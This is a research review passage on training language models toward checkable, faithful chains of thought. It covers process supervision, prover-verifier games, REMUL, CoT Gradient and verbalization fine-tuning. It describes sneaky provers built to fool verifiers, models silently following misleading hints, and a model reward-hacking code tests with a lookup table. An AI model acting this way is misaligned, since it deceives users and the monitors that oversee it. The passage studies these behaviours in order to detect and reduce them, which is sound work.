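A checker that runs after a model has finished can only accept, reject or send back what the model wrote. Developers can instead train the model to write solutions that stand up to checking. The first experiments of this kind used process supervision, in which the model learns from human solutions or from judgements of individual steps, not only from final answers.

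### Learning from steps or from final answers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems. One version learned from final answers alone. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on those that reached the right answer, then repeated the cycle. Another version learned to imitate complete human-written solutions.

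At test time, each version again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers either took the most common answer or used a reward model to choose one. This separate model estimated, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. For each system, human raters then looked for mistakes in 200 solutions that had correct answers.

| What the model learned from | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
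|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training gave similar final answers, but the model trained on final answers made more mistakes in its reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the correct answer, 12.

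The size of the difference in reasoning is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if it counted when either did. Under the same two rules, the 11.4% would be 4.8% and 18.0%.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of supervising steps, because a full solution gives the model far more information than a single number. A closer test started both runs from a model already trained on human solutions. In one run, the researchers continued training on solutions with correct answers. In the other, they used a process reward model, trained on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. The model being trained proposed 96 versions of each step, and training favoured the version that the reward model scored highest.

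Rewarding the steps did not lower accuracy. When each model gave a single answer, 34.4% of answers were wrong with the step reward and 35.0% with the answer reward. When the most common of 96 answers was used instead, the error rates were 17.6% and 20.2%. But the step reward did not visibly improve the reasoning. When reward models chose the solutions, 3.8% of correct answers had a wrong step after training on steps, compared with 3.7% after training on answers. Learning from human solutions and selecting with a reward model had already removed most of the mistakes.

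Surprisingly, the reward model trained only on final-answer labels also judged steps fairly well. Its predictions agreed with human labels for the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. They then used this reward model, without any human labels for steps, to train a version that had never seen a human solution beyond the five examples in its prompt. Wrong final answers fell from 16.6% to 13.8%, and the share of correct answers with wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

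That may not happen outside maths, where a wrong step is more likely to lead to an outcome that people rate highly. An assistant trained on user satisfaction, for example, could learn to manipulate its users. Uesato and colleagues also warn that the written steps may not reflect the model's internal reasoning, so fewer wrong steps do not establish process faithfulness.

Better steps also helped when the system could decline to answer. When it declined the 30% of problems with the lowest reward-model scores, the error rate on the rest fell about fivefold for models trained on human solutions and about threefold for the model trained on final answers. In one case it fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. But if the declined problems count as wrong, final-answer accuracy in that case would be 0.70 × 97.3%, or about 68%, compared with 85.9% when the system answered everything.

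In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported a clearer advantage for process supervision on MATH, a much harder set of problems. They trained one reward model on human labels for individual steps and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of many solutions. The model trained on about 800,000 step labels picked correct solutions more often. With its help, the system solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems.

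OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* calls this a negative alignment tax, at least in maths. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method, so a negative one means the safer method performs better. A post with the same title on the forum LessWrong objects that the experiments measured capability and did not test safety. The result also doesn't show whether a model becomes more or less accurate when training rewards its own steps, because the experiments used the step labels to train the model that picked solutions, not the one that wrote them.

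Rewarding a model for its own steps also requires good scores for those steps. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the scores that process reward models give as often noisy and hard to evaluate. The Chinese company DeepSeek decided against process reward models for its reasoning model R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct, and it expected models to learn to game the scores.

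### A game between a prover and a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues did not need humans to label individual steps. They used two models from the GPT-4 family, a large "prover" that writes solutions and a small "verifier" that scores them. The verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. They reasoned that a solution simple enough for a weak model to check might also be simple enough for a person to check.

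The prover plays one of two roles, depending on its prompt. Training rewards it for solutions that convince the verifier, but these must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The helpful role serves completeness. The sneaky role serves soundness, because the next verifier can learn to reject the wrong solutions that fooled the current one.

Training alternates between the two models:

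1. The researchers train a verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones. In the first round, the solutions come from the initial prover.
2. They train the prover in both roles against this verifier, usually until its sneaky solutions score as high as its correct ones.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and begin the next round with fresh copies of both models.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky solutions changed between rounds of training. One problem says that Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly made Shawna 9 but wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 to make Shawna 15, then multiplied 15 by 5 to make her father 75. The arithmetic in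 the third-round solution is correct, so a verifier can catch the mistake only by going back to the question. In later rounds, the prover needed more training steps to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

The reward itself suggests one way in which this training could lower accuracy. For each problem, the researchers subtracted the average verifier score from the score of each solution. A solution at or below the average got a reward of −1, whether or not it was correct. Above the average, a solution that suited the role got its score as a reward, and one that didn't got minus its score. These invented scores show the effect in the helpful role:

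| Solution | Score relative to the average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Wrong but convincing | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 |

A correct but unconvincing solution earns less reward than a wrong but convincing one. If the prover's most reliable method is too hard for the small verifier to follow, training will push the prover away from it. A reward based only on correctness would treat all correct solutions alike, whether or not they convinced the verifier.

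Kirchner and colleagues also tried giving the same low reward to every solution that didn't suit the role, so a correct helpful solution always beat a wrong one. This worked less well, they think because the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the maths.

### How well people could check, and what it cost

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could follow the solutions by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one, without a calculator or scratch paper. They collected about 16,000 judgements after excluding four people who did no better than chance. They also excluded problems on which a prover's sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong.

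Training for correctness alone made the solutions harder to check. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones. Length may explain some of the difference, because a longer solution is harder to read in 45 seconds.

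After the last round of the game, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as they could check the initial model's. The prover was also much more accurate than the initial model, though less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues plot these accuracies but don't state them in the text. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% for the game and 80% for the correctness-only baseline, a legibility tax of 20 percentage points. If the initial model was right about 40% of the time, these figures match OpenAI's statement that the game achieved half of the improvement from correctness-only training.

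The 20-point figure depends on several choices in the experiment. The prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, which Kirchner and colleagues say may make their estimate "overly pessimistic". The helpful and sneaky roles also shared one set of parameters, so training the sneaky role may have interfered with the helpful one, which became less accurate towards the end of each round. And because the prover spent half its attempts in the sneaky role, it had less practice finding correct answers than the baseline did in the same number of steps.

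The tax also depends on when the baseline's correctness-only training stops. Stopping earlier would have given a less accurate but more readable baseline, and so a smaller tax. Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was a tenth of the usual size, training became unstable and produced weak, poorly written solutions. The researchers could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems. They tested only grade-school maths, so the loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller on harder problems.

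### Solving first and explaining afterwards

If the tax arises because one text has to both solve the problem and be easy to check, separate models could do the two jobs. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this as future work, partly because they feared that pressure on a model's chain of thought could teach it to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then froze it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it.

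The translator also plays two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, while the sneaky translator is given the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The solver and translator started from Llama 2 7B, an open chat model from 2023, and the verifier started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Lee tested accuracy on 1,024 grade-school maths problems.

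| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator got the equivalent of one fewer answer right than the solver, while the ordinary game was 34.7 percentage points less accurate than the solver. On these figures, the translator nearly eliminates the loss in accuracy.

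Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and 99.8% of translations met that standard. They give the translator the solver's answer and prompt it to end with that answer, and training penalises any translation that ends differently. A system that copies nearly every answer must be about as accurate as the solver, however good or bad its explanations are. The result shows that rewriting a solution need not reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a model can reason in a checkable way without losing accuracy.

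Matching the answer is also not the same as process faithfulness. The translator is prompted to use the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. In the lease example, a solver could copy the answer from the note, and the translator could then write a calculation from the rent that misreports how the solver found it. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know the deposit, but anyone monitoring the solver for hidden influences would need to read the solver's own chain of thought, which this method doesn't alter.

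The evidence that the translations are easier to check is also thin. Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They report that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and that the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured. One of their samples shows how a shorter translation can be worse. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. Before training, the translator kept both calculations. After eight rounds, it kept the multiplication but gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

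The sneaky translator's final version of the same problem has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. The two explanations are nearly identical except for the last number, and a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which is right. This is a single example and may not be typical.

Another difficulty is that the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. On those, even a "faithful" translator has to argue for a wrong answer, and the user depends on the verifier to reject the argument. The training reward gives only weak protection. When the solver is wrong, a translation gets −2 if its verifier score is at or below average, and minus its score if it is above average. Kim and Lee scaled the scores and compared four translations at a time, so the second penalty is never worse than about −1.7. Arguments for a wrong answer therefore get a higher reward if they are more convincing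 than average, although the reward is highest just above the average.

The comparison with the ordinary game is also confounded, because the ordinary prover had to write its checkable solution straight away, whereas the translator could build on the solver's finished work. Kim and Lee say that the lack of a chain of thought before the solution could be another main cause of the ordinary game's low accuracy. To separate the two explanations, they would have to let the ordinary prover reason privately first.

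Their game also differed from the original in its models, prompts, training algorithm and verifier loss, and it gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They stopped the game at round four because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one, whereas the translator trained for eight rounds. Their ordinary game achieved only 27% of the gain from correctness-only training (12.7 of 47.4 points), whereas OpenAI reported half. The 34.7-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of the legibility tax in general, and it probably overstates how much accuracy the separation preserved.

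### Rewarding a single language

A much simpler rule requires only that the model reason in one language. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, and its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the mixing to the base model, which was trained on text in several languages, especially English and Chinese. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, which increases with the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the intended language.

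*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* quotes DeepSeek's finding that this reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" but made the reasoning more readable. The quotation gives no figure for the loss. Comparing R1's accuracy with R1-Zero's would not isolate it, because their training also differed in other ways. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 was first trained on a large collection of written reasoning, some of it filtered and corrected by people, and then underwent reinforcement learning with the language reward. Later stages trained it further on both reasoning and other tasks.

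The framework of Kaufmann and colleagues would roughly predict a small loss. A model can describe most calculations in English as well as in a mixture of English and Chinese, so the language reward should rarely conflict with the reward for correct answers. The language reward also requires much less than the prover-verifier game. A chain written entirely in English earns the full reward even if every step in it is wrong, so DeepSeek's result is weak evidence of how much accuracy R1 would lose if it were trained to make its reasoning checkable.

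## Training models so that their stated reasoning determines the answer

A solution, such as one of Kim and Lee's translations, can pass every check and still be an inaccurate account of how the model found it. Other researchers have trained models specifically for process faithfulness. Most report only small changes in accuracy, but whether a change counts as a gain or a loss often depends on the comparison model.

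### Reasoning that other models can finish

If a chain of thought really leads to its answer, another model should be able to take over partway through and reach the same answer. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* turns this idea into a training method called REMUL. The model in training is the "speaker". Three models from different families, each with about 14 billion parameters, act as "listeners". The method works as follows:

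1. The speaker answers a question with a chain of thought.
2. The researchers cut the chain after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines.
3. Each listener gets the question and one of the shortened chains, finishes the reasoning and gives its own answer. It never sees the speaker's answer. The researchers repeat this for all three cuts.
4. The speaker earns one point for every listener answer that matches its own, up to a maximum of nine. GRPO then makes high-scoring chains more likely.
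5. After this training, the researchers separately fine-tune a small set of added parameters on the correct answers. Only the text of the final answer counts in this stage, so it doesn't directly push the model towards any particular reasoning.

Suppose the speaker in the lease example answers $1,800. One listener reaches $1,800 from the first quarter of the chain, two from the first half and all three from the first three-quarters, so the speaker earns six points. It would earn the same score if $1,800 were wrong, because the correct answer isn't used until the last stage.

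The reward tests faithfulness only indirectly. A capable listener can probably work out the deposit without help, so a speaker that copied the note and then wrote out the multiplication would still score well. A speaker could also make its answer easy to match by stating it in the first line. The researchers therefore needed other tests to find out whether training made the model depend more on its reasoning.

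### A gain or a loss, depending on the baseline

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B and a reasoning version of Phi-4 on 1,250 questions from five BIG-Bench Hard tasks. They then tested the models on four other benchmarks: a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard, the logic-grid puzzles of ZebraLogicBench, a set of murder mysteries, and FOLIO, a set of logic questions written in ordinary language. In their hint test, the hint was a remark that the user favoured a certain option, and they searched for particular words to judge whether the model had cited it.

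The table gives averages over the four benchmarks. "Balanced" means that the researchers rewarded listener agreement and correctness together, in a single reward.

| Training | Qwen3-14B: accuracy | Qwen3-14B: hints acknowledged | Phi-4: accuracy | Phi-4: hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3% | 65.9% | 51.5% | 56.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 49.3% | 60.4% |
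| Correctness only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| Balanced | 49.8% | 63.7% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 53.0% | 59.2% |

The listener reward alone lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points for Qwen3 and 2.2 for Phi-4. With the answer fine-tuning added, Qwen3 was 1.8 points (before rounding) more accurate than the original model but about 1.0 point less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone. Phi-4 was 1.5 points above the original and about 1.6 below the correctness-only model.

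The paper emphasises the first comparison and describes REMUL as improving both faithfulness and accuracy. That is true for a developer who would otherwise use the original model. A developer who would otherwise train for correctness loses about a point of accuracy but gets a model that acknowledges hints 4 to 5 points more often. This second comparison corresponds to the legibility tax.

REMUL was less accurate than correctness-only training in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. On ZebraLogicBench, which has 3,259 of the 3,831 test questions, the gap was 2.6 points for Qwen3 and 1.7 for Phi-4. The other three benchmarks are small enough that a difference of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

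The gain over the original model is also hard to attribute to faithful reasoning. Answer fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the faithfulness-only model by 5.0 points for Qwen3 and 3.7 for Phi-4. Some of this increase probably made up for accuracy lost to the listener reward. But the baselines don't include a model that had answer fine-tuning without the listener reward, so it is unclear how accurate the original model would have become with answer fine-tuning alone.

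Training only the answer risks teaching a model to give the right answer regardless of its stated reasoning. The results suggest a mild effect of this kind. For Qwen3, the answer fine-tuning lowered hint acknowledgement from 69.9% to 68.4%. The area over the curve fell from 0.483 to 0.462 in the early-answering test and from 0.739 to 0.728 in the mistake-insertion test. All three figures stayed above the original model's 65.9%, 0.429 and 0.697.

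These areas need careful interpretation because the researchers describe scoring whether the answer at each point was correct, not whether it matched the final answer, so a model could get a larger area by making more mistakes. That can't explain REMUL's improvement over the original, because REMUL got a larger area while making fewer mistakes. The larger area in the early-answering test also suggests that the speaker did not learn to reveal its answer at the start.

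A simpler alternative is to steer the original models' activations towards both correct and faithful answers, without any training. This raised accuracy by less than a point on average, and hint acknowledgement by 1.3 points for Qwen3 and about half a point for Phi-4. The gain in faithfulness is smaller than REMUL's, but it takes much less work to obtain.

### What happened when one reward did both jobs

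The balanced model was less accurate than the original and acknowledged fewer hints. During training, the faithfulness reward rose slowly while the correctness reward stalled, although each had risen when the researchers trained on it alone. They conclude that the two rewards largely cancel each other out.

The weights in the balanced reward may be part of the reason. The reward gives up to nine points for agreement and three for a correct answer. Training therefore favours a wrong answer that all nine continuations reach, which scores 9, over a correct answer that only five reach, which scores 5 + 3 = 8. A larger weight on correctness might have worked better, though perhaps with a smaller gain in faithfulness.

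The researchers also trained models directly on the hint test, rewarding them for citing the hint. Acknowledgement rose to 78.4% for Qwen3 and 65.6% for Phi-4, far above REMUL's figures. But accuracy fell by 4.9 points for Qwen3 and 4.2 for Phi-4, compared with the original models. Qwen3 also did worse than the original on early answering and mistake insertion on all four benchmarks, so it had learned to mention hints while depending less on the rest of its reasoning. This training reduced accuracy more than any other method in the study, yet a developer who used only the hint test would have concluded that it produced by far the most faithful model.

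The results also depend on the number and choice of listeners. With a single listener, picked at random from the three, Qwen3's accuracy fell slightly below the original model's on both benchmarks the researchers checked. With three copies of the speaker as listeners, accuracy held up, but the gain in hint acknowledgement shrank from about 2.7 points to 0.7. Copies of the speaker may share its habits and so reach its answer even from vague reasoning, which different models would be less likely to do.

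Changing the training questions could raise accuracy while lowering faithfulness. When the researchers trained Qwen3 with REMUL on FOLIO's training questions, its accuracy on the FOLIO test rose to 83.0%, compared with 77.3% after training on BIG-Bench Hard. Hint acknowledgement fell to 61.3%, below the original model's 63.0%. The reward formula was the same in both cases, so a method's effect on accuracy in one experiment may not predict its effect on other data well.

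### Changing what the model learns from

REMUL changes the reward. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. They divide each reply into a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A. In faithful reasoning, whatever matters in the prompt reaches the answer by way of the chain. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it goes straight from the prompt to the answer. They set three conditions for a faithful chain:

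- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the chain should leave little doubt about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, or how much one thing reveals about another. For someone who has read the chain, the prompt should reveal almost nothing more about the answer.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so changing the chain can change the answer.

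For the first condition, suppose a question has two options. The entropy is about 0.47 bits if the chain makes one of them 90% likely, and 1 bit if it leaves both equally likely.

A chain can meet one condition and fail the others. Suppose the model always copies its answer from the note but writes that two months at $900 makes $1,800. When the note also gives $1,800, the chain is sufficient, because a reader would expect that answer. If someone changes the note to $1,700, the model answers $1,700 below the same multiplication. The chain is therefore incomplete, because a reader would also need the note to predict the answer. It is also unnecessary, because changing the multiplication wouldn't change the answer.

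To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues have a separate model predict the answer from the chain. For the other two conditions, they calculate how strongly a small change at each token (a word or part of a word) would affect the model's answer. If g is the size of that effect, then

prompt share = sum of g over the prompt ÷ sum of g over the whole text,

chain share = sum of g over the chain ÷ sum of g over the whole text.

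A low prompt share suggests that little information bypasses the chain, and a high chain share suggests that the answer depends on it. Both measures are rough. They cover only small changes, and a longer chain has more tokens to add up, so its share could grow even if the answer depended on it no more than before.

The researchers checked the measures on two models, using science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four AI judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on entropy and the two shares. Another measure of necessity, based on how much the answer changed when the model could not see its chain, gave the opposite ranking. Comparing only two models is a weak test, but it did show that this last measure could mislead.

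Their main training method, CoT Gradient, uses this change to each linear layer of the model:

Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b.

X is the layer's input, with one row for each token, and W and b are the layer's parameters. The mask m is 1 for tokens in the chain of thought and 0 for all others, and ⊙ multiplies each row by its mask value. The symbol sg marks a copy of W that training treats as constant. The two parts add up to XW + b, so the layer's output is unchanged, but only tokens in the chain contribute directly to the updates to W.

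Suppose the model copies $1,800 from the note into its answer and earns a reward. In ordinary training, the computation at the answer's tokens contributes to the parameter update, so training can directly strengthen the model's tendency to read the note while writing the answer. CoT Gradient removes this direct contribution. The protection is only partial because the model uses the same parameters for every token, so a change learned from the chain also alters how it writes the answer.

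The researchers tried three other changes to the update. The first stops the answer from drawing on the prompt while the model learns, the second blocks only the learning signal between the answer and the prompt, and the third disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt. None of them changes the model's attempts or their rewards, and none needs a listener or judge.

### Where total accuracy says little

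Jia and colleagues first trained Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, on arithmetic problems that included the hint "A Stanford professor guessed", followed by a number. The hint was right 75% of the time, and the model earned a reward for a correct answer. Ordinary training and most of the modified versions of it produced about 75% accuracy overall.

This result does not rule out a loss of accuracy from faithfulness. A model that always copies the hint is right only when the hint is right, and scores 75%. A model that ignores the hint and solves three-quarters of the problems also scores 75%. The useful figure is accuracy on problems with a wrong hint, which would be 0% for the first model and 75% for the second.

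By that measure, CoT Gradient did substantially better than ordinary training and the other modifications. The ordinary model increasingly followed wrong hints as training went on, and its chains rarely mentioned them. All four modifications made mentions more common. The count of mentions is crude because it includes any chain containing the hinted number, which could include chains that worked out a correctly hinted answer. The researchers therefore also changed the number in the prompt or in the chain and compared the effects on the answer. For the ordinary model, the prompt increasingly mattered more than the chain. With CoT Gradient, the chain mattered about as much as the prompt, or more.

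In the second experiment, Gemma 3 4B had to repair faulty code and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It could cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. Under every training method, it soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. CoT Gradient and two of the other methods made the model much more likely to reveal the cheating in its chain of thought. This made it easier to monitor, but none of the three methods stopped the cheating or made the model better at repairing code.

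The third experiment is the most informative about accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary maths problems without hints, once with the usual update as a correctness-only baseline and once with CoT Gradient. The two versions matched in accuracy on 1,000 test problems throughout training.

Both models followed wrong hints added to the test problems at similar rates. As ordinary training went on, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. With CoT Gradient, about 90% of the chains that followed a hint eventually mentioned it, though a smaller share may have named it as the reason. CoT Gradient therefore made the model more likely to mention hints, even though it had seen none in training, with no apparent drawback. The result covers one seven-billion-parameter model and one subject, and two of the other modifications needed too much computing to test at that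 size.

### Training a model to admit what influenced it

Developers can teach a model to report what it already does instead of changing how it uses its prompt. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that lets another model predict how the trained model would answer an altered question.

In the main experiments, the original question contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option, and the altered question omits it. The model answers both. The simulator reads the original question, the chain of thought and the answer, then predicts the answer to the altered question. If it predicts correctly, the chain counts as faithful. The chain therefore has to describe the cue's influence when the cue changed the answer, and must not describe any influence when it didn't.

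If a chain fails, the model rewrites it to say that the cue affected its answer. It gets up to ten attempts to write a version from which the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the faithful chains more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely, and the cycle repeats for up to six rounds. Rewriting took two hours to reach a score that reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours to reach. It also barely changed the length of the chains, while reinforcement learning increased the average from 137 words to 187.

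The score is the geometric mean of the monitor's sensitivity and specificity. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the monitor caught 87% of influenced answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Prompting a model to reason faithfully helped far less.

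Hase and Potts report that accuracy usually fell by only one or two points. Their training gave no reward for correct answers, and they suspect that adding one would easily remove the loss, though they did not test this. They measured the loss against the model before training. Training the same model for correctness alone might have raised its accuracy, so the loss against that baseline could be larger. The questions also had only two options, so a model could get half of them right by guessing, and a decline in ability might show up less clearly than on open-ended problems.

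One would expect this method to have a small effect on accuracy, because it doesn't discourage the model from following cues. In one example, the model must say whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving for the morning. The prompt includes the cue "I think the answer is no". Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted this opinion but justified its "no" on moral grounds. After training, it argued that most people would say "yes", then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered "no". Training made the reasoning more honest without changing the answer. The researchers also trained the model on its own answers to many of the questions without cues, to keep those answers stable.

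Faithfulness also improved much less when cues argued against an option, for example by marking it as incorrect. In a test on Qwen3-235B, the monitor's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

Predictions improved by only about two points when a language model wrote more varied alterations, such as asking about a different mixture or changing "most" to "least". On two of the four question sets, even that gain came from the trained model's answers becoming more predictable, while its reasoning became no more informative. Training on cues did not help with these alterations, and training on these alterations did not help with cues. A developer could therefore preserve accuracy and make a model's reasoning much more open about cues without making it more faithful in general.

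### Admitting a shortcut without giving it up

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model would keep admitting to shortcuts if later training rewarded it for taking them. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on chains of thought that acknowledged the influence of two kinds of cue, a step they call verbalization fine-tuning. The model almost never acknowledged the cues by itself, so they had Claude Sonnet 4 edit its chains to add the admission.

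They then used reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. In 90% of the training questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned a reward for choosing it. The other 10% had no cue and rewarded the correct answer. For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning on the original model and on one they had first trained to ignore cues, using a method called consistency training.

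Accuracy in this table is measured on MMLU questions without cues. The last column shows how often the model followed a cue without admitting it, as a share of its replies to questions with cues, averaged over cues not used in the first stage of training.

| First stage of training | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after | Hidden use of cues after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | about 65% | 88% |
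| Verbalization fine-tuning | 70% | about 63% | 6% |
| Consistency training | 71% | about 60% | 99% |

Reinforcement learning taught all three models to follow cues at least 99% of the time, so they got almost every question with a cue wrong. The fine-tuned model was no more accurate than the others on these questions, but its reasoning mentioned the cue's influence in 94% of cases, up from 43% before reinforcement learning, compared with 11% for the original model. A monitor could therefore have caught most of the fine-tuned model's wrong answers.

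Turpin and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't affect performance after reinforcement learning. Their figures are consistent with a loss of about two points on questions without cues, although a gap of that size on 1,000 test questions could be due to chance. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model was three points less accurate than the original.

The admissions may have caused little of that earlier loss. Consistency training lowered accuracy by two points without teaching the model to admit anything, so much of the loss could come from fine-tuning on this kind of data. The verbalization examples also taught some wrong answers. When a cue had misled the model, Claude took the reasoning the model had written without the cue, added the admission and changed the ending to the wrong option. This kept the reasoning consistent with what the model had done, but it may have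 taught the model to give in to cues a little more often.

The later drop of seven to eleven points also affected the original model and probably came from the flawed reward. The final verbalizing Llama model scored ten points lower than the untouched model (63% versus 73%), but the original model also lost eight points under the same reinforcement learning.

Hase and Potts found that verbalization fine-tuning raised the monitor's score by 5 points, compared with 27 for their own method. Their method also penalises false admissions and trains the model away from its unfaithful chains, which may account for part of the difference.

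### A faithfulness reward that changed little

The negative result in *Why2Speak* comes from a different kind of task. An assistant follows a group conversation and has to decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice about 13% of the time, for example when the group has accepted a wrong deadline. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using one of two rewards:

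accuracy reward = 1 if the decision is correct, otherwise 0;

faithfulness reward = accuracy reward × (1 + 0.3 × dep).

Here dep is 1 if shortening the chain of thought changes the decision, and 0 if it doesn't. A wrong decision therefore earns 0, and a correct one earns 1, or 1.3 if it depended on the full chain. Unlike the balanced reward in the REMUL study, this one can never score a wrong answer above a correct one, so a conflict of that kind can't explain the result.

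The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, which gives speaking and staying silent equal weight even though speaking is rarely the correct choice. The model scored 0.536 before training and 0.520 after training with the accuracy reward. Training with two versions of the faithfulness reward, which removed the reasoning in different ways, gave scores of 0.549 and 0.500. The researchers treat these scores as indistinguishable because repeated training runs varied by at least as much.

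Performance still did not improve after the researchers addressed a possible cause, weak training signals. At first, all the attempts in about 15 of every 16 groups earned the same reward, so those groups contributed nothing to GRPO training. The researchers then sampled more varied attempts and trained for longer, which reduced this to about 3 in 16.

The researchers tested whether the decisions depended on the content of the reasoning by changing the chain in two ways. Cutting the original model's chain in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler text of the same length changed 40.3%. Most of the changed decisions went from staying silent to speaking, which is also what the model does when it writes no reasoning. Much of the effect of shortening the chain may therefore come from disrupting the usual format, which the faithfulness reward counted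 as dependence on the reasoning.

The difference between the two rates, 12.6 percentage points, is a better measure of how much the content matters. The researchers calculated this difference for three training runs with each reward.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 | 2.9 |
| Faithfulness | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

The averages differ by 5.6 points before rounding, but the three accuracy runs span 18 points. With only one run per reward, the faithfulness reward could have appeared to help by 18 points or hurt by nearly 5. None of the six trained models reached the original model's 12.6.

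The study did find a large gap between models that wrote out their reasoning and one that didn't. When the researchers trained the same base model to give its decision immediately, macro-F1 rose to 0.620, and the model missed only 7.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 57.9% for the original model, which reasoned first. This comparison mixes the effect of writing no reasoning with the effect of extra training, so it doesn't measure how much enforcing faithfulness reduces accuracy. But a developer who cared only about the decisions would have chosen the model with no reasoning to inspect. When the researchers made that model reason before deciding, its macro-F1 fell to 0.367.

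## Training models to ground their steps in documents and images

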